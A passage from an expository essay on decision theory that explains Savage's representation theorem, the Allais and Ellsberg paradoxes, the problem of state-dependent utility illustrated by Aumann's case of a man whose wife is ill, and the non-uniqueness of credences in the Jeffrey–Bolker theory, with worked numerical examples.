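P5 requires only that the agent prefer at least one consequence to another. If she were indifferent between all consequences, her choices between bets would reveal nothing about her beliefs.

P6 is more demanding. Suppose she prefers act *f* to act *g*, and take any consequence, good or bad. P6 requires that she can divide the states into finitely many cells, each so unlikely that she would still prefer *f* to *g* if this consequence replaced the outcome of either act in any one cell. If she prefers one job to another, for instance, she must still prefer it when it comes with some small enough extra chance of death. Someone who would refuse any additional risk of death, however small, violates P6.

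Savage's first six axioms are enough for acts with finitely many possible consequences, and P7 extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many. Under P7, if *f* is at least as good, given some event, as getting any one of *g*'s consequences in that event for certain, then *f* must be at least as good as *g* given that event. Abdellaoui and Wakker report that Hartmann proved in 2020 that P3 follows from Savage's other axioms. His proof depends on P7, so P3 is still needed if the theorem is limited to acts with finitely many consequences.

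### From bets to a ranking of events

The proof begins with the bets in P4. The observer offers the agent a choice between two bets, one that gives her a prize if *A* happens and one that gives her the same prize if *B* happens. If she finds the first bet at least as good as the second, the observer counts *A* as at least as likely as *B*. This gives a complete and transitive ranking of all events, in which no event ranks below the impossible one.

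The ranking also has a property that resembles addition. If an event *C* cannot happen together with *A* or *B*, then *A* is at least as likely as *B* exactly when "*A* or *C*" is at least as likely as "*B* or *C*". This follows from P2, since the bets on the two larger events both pay the prize if *C* happens, and a shared consequence should not affect her preference.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proposed these properties as the laws of comparative likelihood and hoped that any ranking that obeyed them would match some probability function. Gaifman and Liu mention a counterexample with only five states, in which a ranking of events obeys all of de Finetti's laws but no probability function fits it. Even when one does fit, a ranking of only a few events usually allows many others. Savage needed P6 to guarantee that exactly one probability function fits the ranking.

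### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose *A* is the event that the local team wins on Saturday, and somebody is going to toss a coin three times, which can produce eight sequences of heads and tails. If the agent is indifferent between winning a prize on any one of these sequences and winning it on any other, she considers the sequences equally likely. Their probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/8.

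The observer now looks at her choices between bets on the match and bets on the coin. She would rather bet on *A* than on three of the eight sequences, but would rather bet on four of them than on *A*. Her credence in *A* is therefore between 3/8 and 4/8 (0.375 and 0.5).

A fourth toss splits each of the eight cells in two. Three of the old cells are now six of sixteen, and four are now eight, so the observer asks her to choose between *A* and seven of the sixteen. Her credence is between 7/16 and 8/16 if she prefers *A*, and between 6/16 and 7/16 if she prefers the seven cells. Each further toss halves the interval, and after ten tosses it is less than 0.001 wide. Only one number lies in all these intervals, however many tosses there are, and that number is her credence in *A*.

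The calculation does not use the value of the prize. The coin also does not have to be independent of the match, because the observer only compares two bets.

Savage's axioms do not mention coins, so he had to prove that equally likely cells exist. He cut an event into two pieces and a remainder, such that either piece together with the remainder is at least as likely as the other piece. He then repeatedly moved parts of the remainder into the two pieces, each time moving a portion at least as likely as what was left. The remainder therefore shrinks by at least half at each step. He obtained two equally likely halves by joining infinitely many of these parts to the pieces, and he could keep halving to make the cells as small as he liked.

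An observer can also use a nearly even partition, made up of *n* equally likely cells and a remainder less likely than any one of them. Abdellaoui and Wakker show that an event at least as likely as *k* cells, but no more likely than *k* + 1, has a probability between *k*/(*n* + 1) and (*k* + 1)/*n*. With a hundred cells and *k* = 42, the probability lies between about 0.416 and 0.43.

### From credences to utilities

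Now that the observer knows the agent's credences, he can measure her utilities. With the holiday at 1 and nothing at 0, the book again has utility 0.5 if she finds it as good as an even bet on the holiday. The observer no longer needs Ramsey's chain of midpoints to measure other consequences ranked between nothing and the holiday. If she finds a consequence exactly as good as a bet that gives her the holiday if some event happens and nothing otherwise, its utility is her probability for that event.

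Suppose an act yields the holiday if the team wins, the book if it draws and nothing if it loses, and her credences in these results are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the team draws, the book is exactly as good to her as getting the holiday on a part of that event with half its probability. By P2, the observer can replace the book with this bet without changing how good the whole act is. The resulting act yields the holiday with probability 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which equals the original act's expected utility, 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0. In the same way, he can turn any act whose consequences are no better than the holiday and no worse than nothing into a bet on the holiday, and of two such bets she prefers the one she is more likely to win.

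This version of the argument comes from Abdellaoui and Wakker. Savage's own argument was longer and used an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about gambles with given probabilities.

If an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there is exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function *u*, such that she finds *f* at least as good as *g* exactly when the expected utility of *f* is at least as high as that of *g*. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. P is finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage, like de Finetti, did not require this for infinitely many events.

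This solves the umbrella problem as Savage understood it. Suppose the neighbour knows that the walker is indifferent about taking her umbrella, and indifferent between betting on rain and betting on one of ten equally likely cells. Then her credence in rain is 0.1, and the loss from a soaking must be 10. But the probability is unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. If utility can depend on the state, other probabilities also fit her preferences.

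### Infinitely many states

No finite set of states can satisfy P6. Suppose the only states are the six faces of a fair die. The agent would rather bet on "one or two" than on "three". P6 then requires a partition of the states into cells so small that adding any one of them to "three" still leaves an event less likely than "one or two". But the smallest possible cell is a single face, and "three or four" is as likely as "one or two".

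The usual remedy is to describe the states in more detail. If each state also specifies the results of a series of coin tosses, every face of the die splits into as many cells as needed. I think this makes P6 less objectionable than it looks, since an observer who stops after ten tosses still obtains a credence to within 0.001. Without the tosses, the omelet maker's preferences among his three acts limit his credences and utilities but don't fix them. He may break the sixth egg straight into the bowl because he is almost sure that it is good, or because he hates washing saucers.

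To form exact halves, Savage's proof also has to join infinitely many pieces, which requires at least as many events as there are real numbers. He admitted that this was an odd requirement for a theory whose probabilities are only finitely additive, but he saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu avoid it by leaving the small remainders in place and tracking all of them at once as they make the partition finer. Their proof still requires infinitely many events, but only as many as there are whole numbers, and it yields the same unique probability.

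### Acts that nobody could perform

To define a preference between consequences, Savage needed a constant act for each one, meaning an act that yields that consequence in every state. In the omelet example, one constant act yields a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. In an earlier paper, *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu called such transfers of consequences between states "miraculous". They also give the example of a traveller whose flight may be cancelled. Arriving by plane on time is a possible consequence if the flight leaves, but the corresponding constant act has her arrive by that plane even if it never took off. She has to imagine this and rank it against taking the train.

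*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* objects that Savage's agent must also rank acts she thinks impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends these demands on the grounds that we can add hypothetical acts to the list without changing the agent's preferences among the real ones, so the larger list does not restrict her. This is true, but the theorem gets its unique probability from the additional preferences, and an observer cannot see her choose acts that are impossible to offer. He would have to ask her what she prefers and trust that she has a definite answer.

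Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose these acts are getting $10 and getting nothing, which can happen whether the egg is good or rotten. The man's choices among bets for $10 reveal his probabilities. Suppose his credence that the egg is good is 0.8. The observer then offers him an act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, so he doesn't have to imagine making a good omelet from a rotten egg. If he finds this act exactly as good as winning $10 on some part of the event "the egg is good" that has probability 0.2, then the omelet has utility 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, on a scale where nothing is 0 and $10 is 1.

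The method works for every consequence that some act yields in a non-null event, and it gives an expected utility for every act with finitely many possible consequences. The paper gives up acts with infinitely many consequences, which it argues people never face in practice. This seems a small loss compared with the benefit of removing so many miracles.

Some impossible acts remain. Like Savage, Gaifman and Liu assume that any two acts can be combined into a third, which has one act's consequences in some states and the other's in the rest. Combining "break it into the bowl" if the egg is good with "throw it away" if it is rotten gives an act that yields a six-egg omelet or a five-egg omelet, with no waste and no saucer to wash. The man would like to do this, but he would have to know whether the egg was rotten before he opened it.

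### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate P2. The usual version has prizes of $1 million and $5 million. We can picture it as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, of which the agent will draw one:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
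| Gamble 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A makes them rich for certain, but prefer 2B to 2A, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large. Within each pair, the two gambles have the same prize for tickets 12 to 100. Only this shared prize changes between the pairs, so by P2 anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should also prefer 2A to 2B.

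No utilities fit the popular choices either. If winning nothing has utility 0, choosing 1A over 1B implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and choosing 2B over 2A implies the opposite.

Savage made the popular choices himself when Allais tested him in Paris in 1952. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, recounts that Savage then rearranged the problem, reversed his preferences, and concluded that he had corrected an error. He held that his theory describes how a rational person should choose, so hasty choices cannot refute it. In his view, a person who has provisionally accepted the theory should think over any case in which it seems to lead her astray, and decide whether to keep her first impression or follow the theory.

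This reply may persuade anyone who looks at the table and feels as Savage did, but someone else could study the table and still want the certain million. Savage conceded that if a person said the axioms offended his taste, he could not really prove that person wrong, and could only describe his own discomfort at breaking them. The reply is also little use to an observer who wants to learn about people's minds from their actual choices. If a person chooses 1A and 2B, the observer has no utility function to find.

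Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that even Savage's case for the theory as a standard of rationality relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. In Shafer's view, analysing a decision by expected utility means comparing it with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and this comparison may be good or bad.

### The Ellsberg choices

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a case in which the comparison seems bad. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent draws one ball and can win $100:

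| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. But the first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. The two pairs differ only in the prize for yellow, which is the same for both bets in each pair, so these choices also violate P2.

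In Allais's case, the probabilities are stated, but an observer cannot find utilities that fit the popular choices. Ellsberg's case has only two prizes, so the utilities hardly matter, but the observer cannot find credences that fit the choices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He also insisted that people made them deliberately, not out of confusion, and that a simple decision rule could describe their behaviour.

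The statistician Howard Raiffa defended Savage. According to Zappia, Raiffa ran sessions with similar problems and found that people who were initially inclined to violate the axioms complied with them once he suggested another way of looking at the problem. He thought they needed to be taught how to deal with uncertainty. Ellsberg answered that Raiffa's reformulation left out significant information from the original problem.

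Savage never published a proper reply. Ellsberg reported that Savage had deliberately violated his own axioms when tested in February 1958, and Zappia found no denial of this in Savage's published work or surviving letters. Savage wrote about vague beliefs in general, calling vagueness "a truth, sometimes unpleasant but not to be escaped by a new theory". In his letters, he was more open-minded than he had been towards Allais. He was willing to consider changing his axioms if his critics could produce a precise alternative, but neither Ellsberg nor his fellow critic William Fellner could do so at the time.

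## Is that probability still unique if a prize is worth more in some states?

Utility is state-dependent if a prize is worth more to the agent in some states than in others, as an umbrella is worth more on a wet day. If utility can be state-dependent, someone who obeys all seven of Savage's axioms could have almost any credences.

### Rescaling credences and utilities

Suppose an agent's credences in rain and dry weather are both 0.5, and she values every prize equally in either weather. The holiday again has utility 1, the book 0.5, the pen 0.25 and nothing 0. An observer could also describe her as having a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather, if he multiplies all her utilities by 0.625 in rain and by 2.5 in dry weather. Her options have the same expected utilities on both descriptions:

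| Option | Credences 0.5 and 0.5 | Credences 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday if it rains, otherwise nothing | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Pen if it rains, otherwise the book | 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.8 × 0.15625 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.375 |

The totals agree because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Raising her credence in rain makes rainy-day prizes count for more, and lowering their utility cancels the effect.

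The same method works for any number of states. Write *cᵢ* for her credence in state *i* and *u* for her utility function. Choose a positive number *aᵢ* for each state, divide all utilities in that state by *aᵢ*, and multiply the credence by *aᵢ*. The new credences may not add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total, *N* = Σ *cᵢaᵢ*. An act that yields *xᵢ* in state *i* now has the expected utility

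Σ (*cᵢaᵢ* / *N*) × (*u*(*xᵢ*) / *aᵢ*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *cᵢu*(*xᵢ*)

Each *aᵢ* cancels, leaving the original expected utility divided by *N*. Since *N* is positive and the same for every act, the ranking of acts does not change. In the example, *aᵢ* is 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, and *N* is 1.

The observer can assign her any credences he likes in this way, as long as he doesn't change a zero credence to a positive one or the reverse. He can give her a credence of 0.99 in rain by supposing that prizes are worth about half as much to her in rain and fifty times as much in dry weather.

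Savage's axioms cannot rule this out, because they are conditions on preferences, and her preferences are the same on every description. P3, for example, holds on both descriptions in the table, since multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number does not change how the prizes rank in that state.

Savage's uniqueness result still holds, but only one probability function is guaranteed to fit the agent's preferences only if we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. Her preferences among Savage's acts cannot show that this assumption is true. Baccelli (2017) concludes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that without it, her preferences establish very little about her credences. But if she cares which prize she gets in some event, she must give that event a credence above zero.

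### Lotteries and coins

Objective lotteries do not remove this freedom. In the framework of Anscombe and Aumann, an act can yield a lottery in each state, such as a 30% chance of the holiday if it rains, and the book if it stays dry. The utility of a lottery in a state is the average utility of its prizes in that state, weighted by the stated probabilities. Dividing the utility of every prize in that state by *aᵢ* therefore divides the utility of every lottery there by *aᵢ* too, and the calculation above still holds. The example act has an expected utility of 0.4 on both descriptions in the table.

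Lotteries can show that the book is worth half as much as the holiday both when it rains and when it is dry, but not whether the holiday is worth as much in rain as in dry weather. Anscombe and Aumann therefore also had to assume state-independent utility to separate credences from utilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this assumption makes the model much less general, and that imposing such restrictions for mathematical elegance "is not good scholarship".

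Comparing bets on an event with bets on a coin doesn't make the probability unique either. The walker with the umbrella was indifferent between betting on rain and betting on one of ten equally likely cells, which seemed to show that her credence in rain was 0.1. But suppose the prize is worth 2 to her in rain and 1 in dry weather, and that the weather doesn't affect the coin. If her credence in rain is *r*, the bet on rain is worth 2*r*. The bet on the cell can pay out in either weather, so it is worth 0.1 × (2*r* + 1 − *r*). She is indifferent between them when *r* is 1/19, or about 0.05.

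### The man whose wife is ill

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Leonard Savage on 8 January 1971. The economist Jacques Drèze published their correspondence in 1987. In Aumann's case, a man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer wants to learn from the man's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive.

The man would be much unhappier if she died, but this alone does not mislead the observer. If her death lowered the utility of every sum of money by the same amount, it would lower the expected utility of every bet equally. The observer is misled if her death would change how much difference money makes to him.

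Baccelli calls the man Mr Smith and considers four ways he might react. Suppose that his credence in his wife's survival is 0.5, and that the utility of money to him equals its amount if she lives. If she died, he would be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much. He is then indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and winning $100 if she dies. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but an observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him in either case will infer that his credence in her survival is 2/3.

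If Mr Smith would instead be so devastated by her death that no sum of money mattered to him, he would be indifferent between all bets that differ only in what they pay if she dies. He would still satisfy all the axioms, but her death would be a null event, so Savage's theorem would give it a probability of zero even though he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

An observer could detect the other two reactions. In one, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, and the utility of money would then be its square root. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event with credence 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death. His preference depends on the prize,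 which violates P4.

Finally, Mr Smith might become an ascetic who would rather have less money than more if his wife died. Winning a bet on her death would then leave him with money he didn't want, so he would prefer a bet on something impossible, which violates P3.

An observer who only wants to predict Mr Smith's bets can describe him either as downhearted or as simply more confident that his wife will live, because he would place the same bets in both cases. But Baccelli supposes that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. She needs to know whether he thinks her chance of survival is one half or two thirds. Similarly, Grant and Karni show that an employer who relies on the wrong credence–utility pair may design an incentive contract that leads an employee to act against the employer's interests.

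### Dollars and yen

One response is to define an agent's credences as the ones we get by assuming that each prize has the same utility in every state. But those credences can depend on which prizes we use, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990).

In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow. An agent is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if the rate is 150. If a dollar has the same utility for her at both rates, her credence in each rate is 0.5.

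But $1 is worth 100 yen at one rate and 150 yen at the other, so she is indifferent between winning 100 yen if the rate is 100 and winning 150 yen if the rate is 150. Suppose a second observer pays her in yen and assumes that a yen has the same utility for her at both rates. If the sums are small enough for utility to be proportional to money, this observer will infer that her credence *P* that the rate will be 100 satisfies 100*P* = 150(1 − *P*), so *P* is 0.6.

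Both observers find that she obeys the axioms. If they offered both currencies together, she would violate P3, because her preference between 125 yen and $1 reverses from one exchange rate to the other. This would show that at least one currency has state-dependent utility, but not which. Perhaps both do, because she cares about what she can buy and prices also depend on the exchange rate.

### Describing consequences more fully

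Savage answered Aumann as he had answered the picnic example, by describing the consequences in more detail. In his view, Mr Smith's prizes are outcomes such as "$50 and my wife has died" and "$50 and my wife has recovered", rather than sums of money. These consequences differ, so their utilities can differ without any utility depending on the state. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, likewise warns that ranking events by bets makes good sense "only if all components of value reside in the consequences".

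With the new descriptions, an observer could still rescale the utilities, for example by dividing the utility of "$50 and my wife has recovered" by a different number in each state. But he now has a reason not to. If a consequence already includes everything Mr Smith cares about, nothing is left that could make it worth more in one state than in another.

This is a good reason, but the method requires preferences that nobody can observe, such as preferences involving a constant act that yields "$50 and my wife has recovered" even if the operation killed her. Savage's framework includes such constant acts. Baccelli also objects that the method makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

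Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem needs only two constant acts, such as getting $10 and getting nothing. But finding the agent's credences still requires assuming that the gap in utility between $10 and nothing is the same in every state. This is reasonable if the observer wants to know whether someone thinks an egg is rotten, because a rotten egg hardly changes the value of $10. It isn't reasonable if the observer wants to know whether a man thinks his wife has died, because her death could change how much $10 is worth to him.

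### Asking for hypothetical preferences

The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* concludes that observable choices do not identify an agent's credences in events she cannot influence, and suggests using hypothetical preferences. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Edi Karni and David Schmeidler base their method on an agent's ability to adjust her preferences when she gets new information about how likely the states are.

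In the version that Baccelli describes, the observer asks Mr Smith to compare lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and my wife has recovered", with stated probabilities. The observer might ask him to suppose that her chance of survival is exactly one half. If Mr Smith is downhearted, he will then be indifferent between these lotteries:

- an even chance of "$50 and she has recovered" or "nothing and she has died"
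- an even chance of "nothing and she has recovered" or "$100 and she has died"

This comparison does not depend on Mr Smith's own credences, so the observer learns from it that $100 would make as much difference to him if she died as $50 would if she lived. In the real bets, he is indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and winning $100 if she dies. Since these prizes are equally valuable to him, his credence in her survival must be 0.5.

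This works only if Mr Smith adopts the stated probabilities. Suppose his credence in her survival is 0.8 and he cannot set it aside. If $100 is worth 50 to him when she dies, he will be indifferent between $12.50 if she lives and $100 if she dies, since 0.8 × 12.5 and 0.2 × 50 are both 10. If he ignores the stated chance, he will give the same answer to the hypothetical question, and the observer will take the stated chance, whatever it is, to be his credence. When the stated chance is 0.5, the observer will conclude that $12.50 if she lives and $100 if she dies are equally valuable to him, and that his credence is 0.5.

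The observer can check for this by changing the stated chance of survival to 0.9. If Mr Smith gives the same answer as before, he is ignoring the stated chance.

Karni and Schmeidler's theorem also requires comparisons between lotteries with different chances of survival, such as "$100 and she has recovered" for certain and "nothing and she has died" for certain. Baccelli cites a proof that comparisons between lotteries with the same chance of survival are not enough to determine Mr Smith's credences uniquely. But nobody could face a choice between these two certainties, because anyone choosing between two options has only one set of beliefs about whether his wife is alive. Theories based on conditional preferences have the same difficulty, because they rely on whether Mr Smith would prefer one act, knowing that the operation succeeds, to another act, knowing that it fails.

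Mr Smith could easily say which outcome he prefers, so such preferences are meaningful. Ramsey's agent ranked whole possible worlds in much the same way. But the observer has to rely on Mr Smith's own report of these preferences, and an observer willing to do that could just ask him how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. Karni and Schmeidler's method has the advantage of also using his real bets, so the credences it finds are ones he is prepared to act on.

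The method can also show why some events are null. Suppose the death of Mr Smith's wife is a null event for him. Hypothetical questions can show whether money would still matter to him if she died. If it would, he must think her death is impossible. If it would not, the observer still can't determine his credence in her death.

### Agents who can influence the state

Drèze tried to solve this problem using only choices. His agents can influence which state occurs, which economists call moral hazard. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, he supposes that an agent who accepts a bet also picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, and that the observer cannot see this strategy. One of his examples is an archer who may miss the target on purpose if he has bet on missing.

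Suppose the archer's credence that he will hit the target is 0.8 if he aims carefully and 0.2 if he doesn't. An observer who wants to rescale these credences must multiply his credence in a hit by some number *a* and his credence in a miss by some number *b*. He has to use the same two numbers for both ways of shooting, and both pairs of new credences must have the same total. If he adjusted the totals separately, he would change the value of bets for which the archer aims carefully relative to the others, which would change the archer's preferences. So

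0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*

which holds only if *a* and *b* are equal. The observer can no longer trade credence against utility.

To detect this influence, Drèze weakened one of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, which requires an agent not to care whether a random device selects one of two acts before or after the state becomes known. The archer does care, because if a coin will decide whether he wins money for a hit or for a miss, he wants to see how it lands before he shoots.

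Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, shows that influence is not always enough. In his counterexample, an agent can change the probability of each of three states, but the first and third states always have equal probabilities. We can halve the first probability, leave the second alone and multiply the third by 1.5:

| Credences before rescaling | Credences after rescaling |
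|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The new credences add up to 1 whatever the agent does. If we also double her utilities in the first state and multiply those in the third by two thirds, her preferences don't change. Drèze and his co-author Aldo Rustichini had thought that an agent's choices would identify her credences if she could influence the probability of every state. The counterexample shows that she must also be able to vary the probabilities independently enough to rule out a fixed relation like this one.

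Baccelli also questions whether Drèze's method finds the credences the observer wanted. The method can reveal that the archer's credence in a hit is 0.8 if he aims carefully and 0.2 if he doesn't. To learn his overall credence in a hit, the observer would also need to know his credence that he will aim carefully. Karni later developed a similar approach that assumes the observer can see the agent's actions, but it too yields credences that depend on those actions.

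Drèze and Rustichini acknowledged that their approach does not help with events the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. It also does not help in Aumann's case, because Mr Smith cannot influence his wife's operation.

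## What do preferences leave undetermined in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory?

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), avoids Savage's impossible acts and lets the value of a prize vary with the circumstances. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain on Saturday" or "I win $50 and my wife has recovered". But this ranking determines less than Savage's ranking of acts does. An observer could know all of an agent's preferences among propositions and still not know whether she thinks good news or bad news is more likely.

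### One ranking for everything

In Jeffrey's theory, preferring *A* to *B* means that the agent would rather learn that *A* is true than that *B* is true. An act is a proposition that she believes she can make true, so "I take my umbrella" belongs to the same ranking as "it rains". Jeffrey gave every proposition both a credence and a value, which he called its desirability, whereas Savage gave probabilities to events and utilities to consequences.

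The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each. For two incompatible propositions *A* and *B*,

des(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) × des(*A*) + P(*B*) × des(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)]

Suppose a woman has applied for a job, and her credence is 0.4 that she will get it and 0.6 that she won't. Getting the job has desirability 1.5 and not getting it has desirability −1. She is certain that she will either get the job or not, and the desirability of that proposition is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0. Jeffrey usually chose the scale so that a proposition the agent is certain of has desirability 0, which makes good news positive and bad news negative.

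Jeffrey's formula gives a proposition the same desirability however finely we divide it. If the job may be in her home town (desirability 3) or elsewhere (desirability 0), and she thinks these equally likely, the desirability of getting the job is still 1.5. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property, because people facing real decisions never describe the outcomes in full. Savage's formula is sure to be right only if the consequences specify everything the agent cares about.

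Having credences about one's own acts is stranger. Suppose the agent prefers *A* to *B* and can do either. Since she would do *A*, the news that she will do one or the other seems as good as the news that she will do *A*. But if she gives any credence to doing *B*, the news that she will do one or the other is worse according to the formula. Fishburn takes this to suggest that choice in Jeffrey's theory is partly a matter of chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi argued that credences in one's own acts make no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that deliberation often requires them.

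### Bolker's axioms

Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) presented it to philosophers. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and that they satisfy two axioms about the ranking of disjunctions.

The averaging axiom applies to any two incompatible propositions *A* and *B*. If *A* is better than *B*, then "*A* or *B*" must be worse than *A* and better than *B*. If they are equally good, "*A* or *B*" must be just as good.

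The impartiality axiom concerns credence. Suppose the applicant will also toss a coin, which she doesn't care about, and consider these propositions:

- *A*: she gets the job and the coin lands heads
- *B*: she gets the job and the coin lands tails
- *C*: she does not get the job

Suppose an agent ranks *A* and *B* as equally good and *C* as worse. Joining *C* to either of them with "or" then makes the news worse, and it lowers the value of the less likely one more. If "*A* or *C*" is as good as "*B* or *C*", she must think *A* and *B* equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever proposition takes the place of *C*. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that rankings that satisfy only averaging are too general for decision theory, and that impartiality makes them fit Jeffrey's formula.

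Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. If *A* is better than *C* but worse than *B*, and a sequence of ever wider or ever narrower propositions converges to *A*, then from some point on every proposition in the sequence must also be better than *C* and worse than *B*.

Bolker's last requirement is that the propositions form an atomless algebra, in which any proposition that could be true divides into two incompatible propositions, each of which could be true. For example, "it rains" divides into "it rains and the coin lands heads" and "it rains and the coin lands tails". No proposition describes the world completely, so the ranking does not include Ramsey's possible worlds. Bolker also allowed "or" to join infinitely many propositions. Zoltan Domotor later found conditions for a finite algebra, but Fishburn says that the main one has little intuitive appeal and that Bolker's uniqueness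 result does not carry over.

If an agent's preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, there are a credence function P and a desirability function des that obey the averaging formula, and des ranks the propositions in her order of preference. Bolker gave every possible proposition a credence above zero. Jeffrey later modified the axioms to allow zero credences, and gave a proposition with zero credence the same desirability as a certainty.

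### A different pair with the same preferences

Bolker's uniqueness theorem says that another pair, P′ and des′, fits the same preferences exactly when there are numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that, for every proposition *X* that could be true,

P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (*c* × des(*X*) + *d*)

des′(*X*) = (*a* × des(*X*) + *b*) / (*c* × des(*X*) + *d*)

The numbers must meet three conditions:

- *c* × des(*X*) + *d* is positive for every such *X*, so that no credence becomes zero or negative
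- *c* × des(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a certain proposition, so that its credence remains 1
- *ad* is greater than *bc*, so that better propositions still have higher desirabilities

If *c* is 0, then *d* must be 1, so the credences don't change and the desirabilities change only in their zero and unit. Any other value of *c* changes the credences too.

Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1. For getting the job, *c* × des(*X*) + *d* is 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75. For not getting it, it is 0.5 × (−1) + 1 = 0.5. Multiplying the credences by these numbers, and dividing the desirabilities by them, gives:

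| | Original credence | Original desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| She does not get it | 0.6 | −1 | 0.3 | −2 |

In the original pair, the applicant thinks she probably won't get the job, whereas in the new pair she thinks she probably will, but values it less and would be more disappointed without it. The average is still 0, because 0.7 × 0.86 and 0.3 × 2 are both about 0.6.

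We can check that no preference has changed by comparing any two propositions *X* and *Y*. A little algebra gives

des′(*X*) − des′(*Y*) = (*ad* − *bc*) × (des(*X*) − des(*Y*)) / [(*c* × des(*X*) + *d*) × (*c* × des(*Y*) + *d*)]

The three conditions make *ad* − *bc* and both factors in the denominator positive. The difference in desirability therefore keeps its sign, so *X* is still better than *Y* if it was better originally.

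The new pair must also obey the averaging formula. Multiplying its credence by its desirability gives

P′(*X*) × des′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (*a* × des(*X*) + *b*)

If *A* and *B* are incompatible, P(*A*) and P(*B*) add up to P(*A* or *B*). By the original averaging formula, the products P(*A*) × des(*A*) and P(*B*) × des(*B*) add up to P(*A* or *B*) × des(*A* or *B*). Adding the equations for *A* and *B* therefore gives the equation for "*A* or *B*". The new credences also add up, and dividing the sum of the new products P′ × des′ by the sum of the new credences gives des′(*A* or *B*), as the formula requires.

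Originally, the gap in desirability between getting the job and the average was larger than the gap between the average and not getting it. The new pair reverses this order, so desirability doesn't have even the interval scale that utility has in Savage's theory. Setting *a* to 1.5 instead of 1 would give the new pair the same zero and unit as the original, so any proposition with desirability 0 or 1 would keep it, but the credence in getting the job would still be 0.7.

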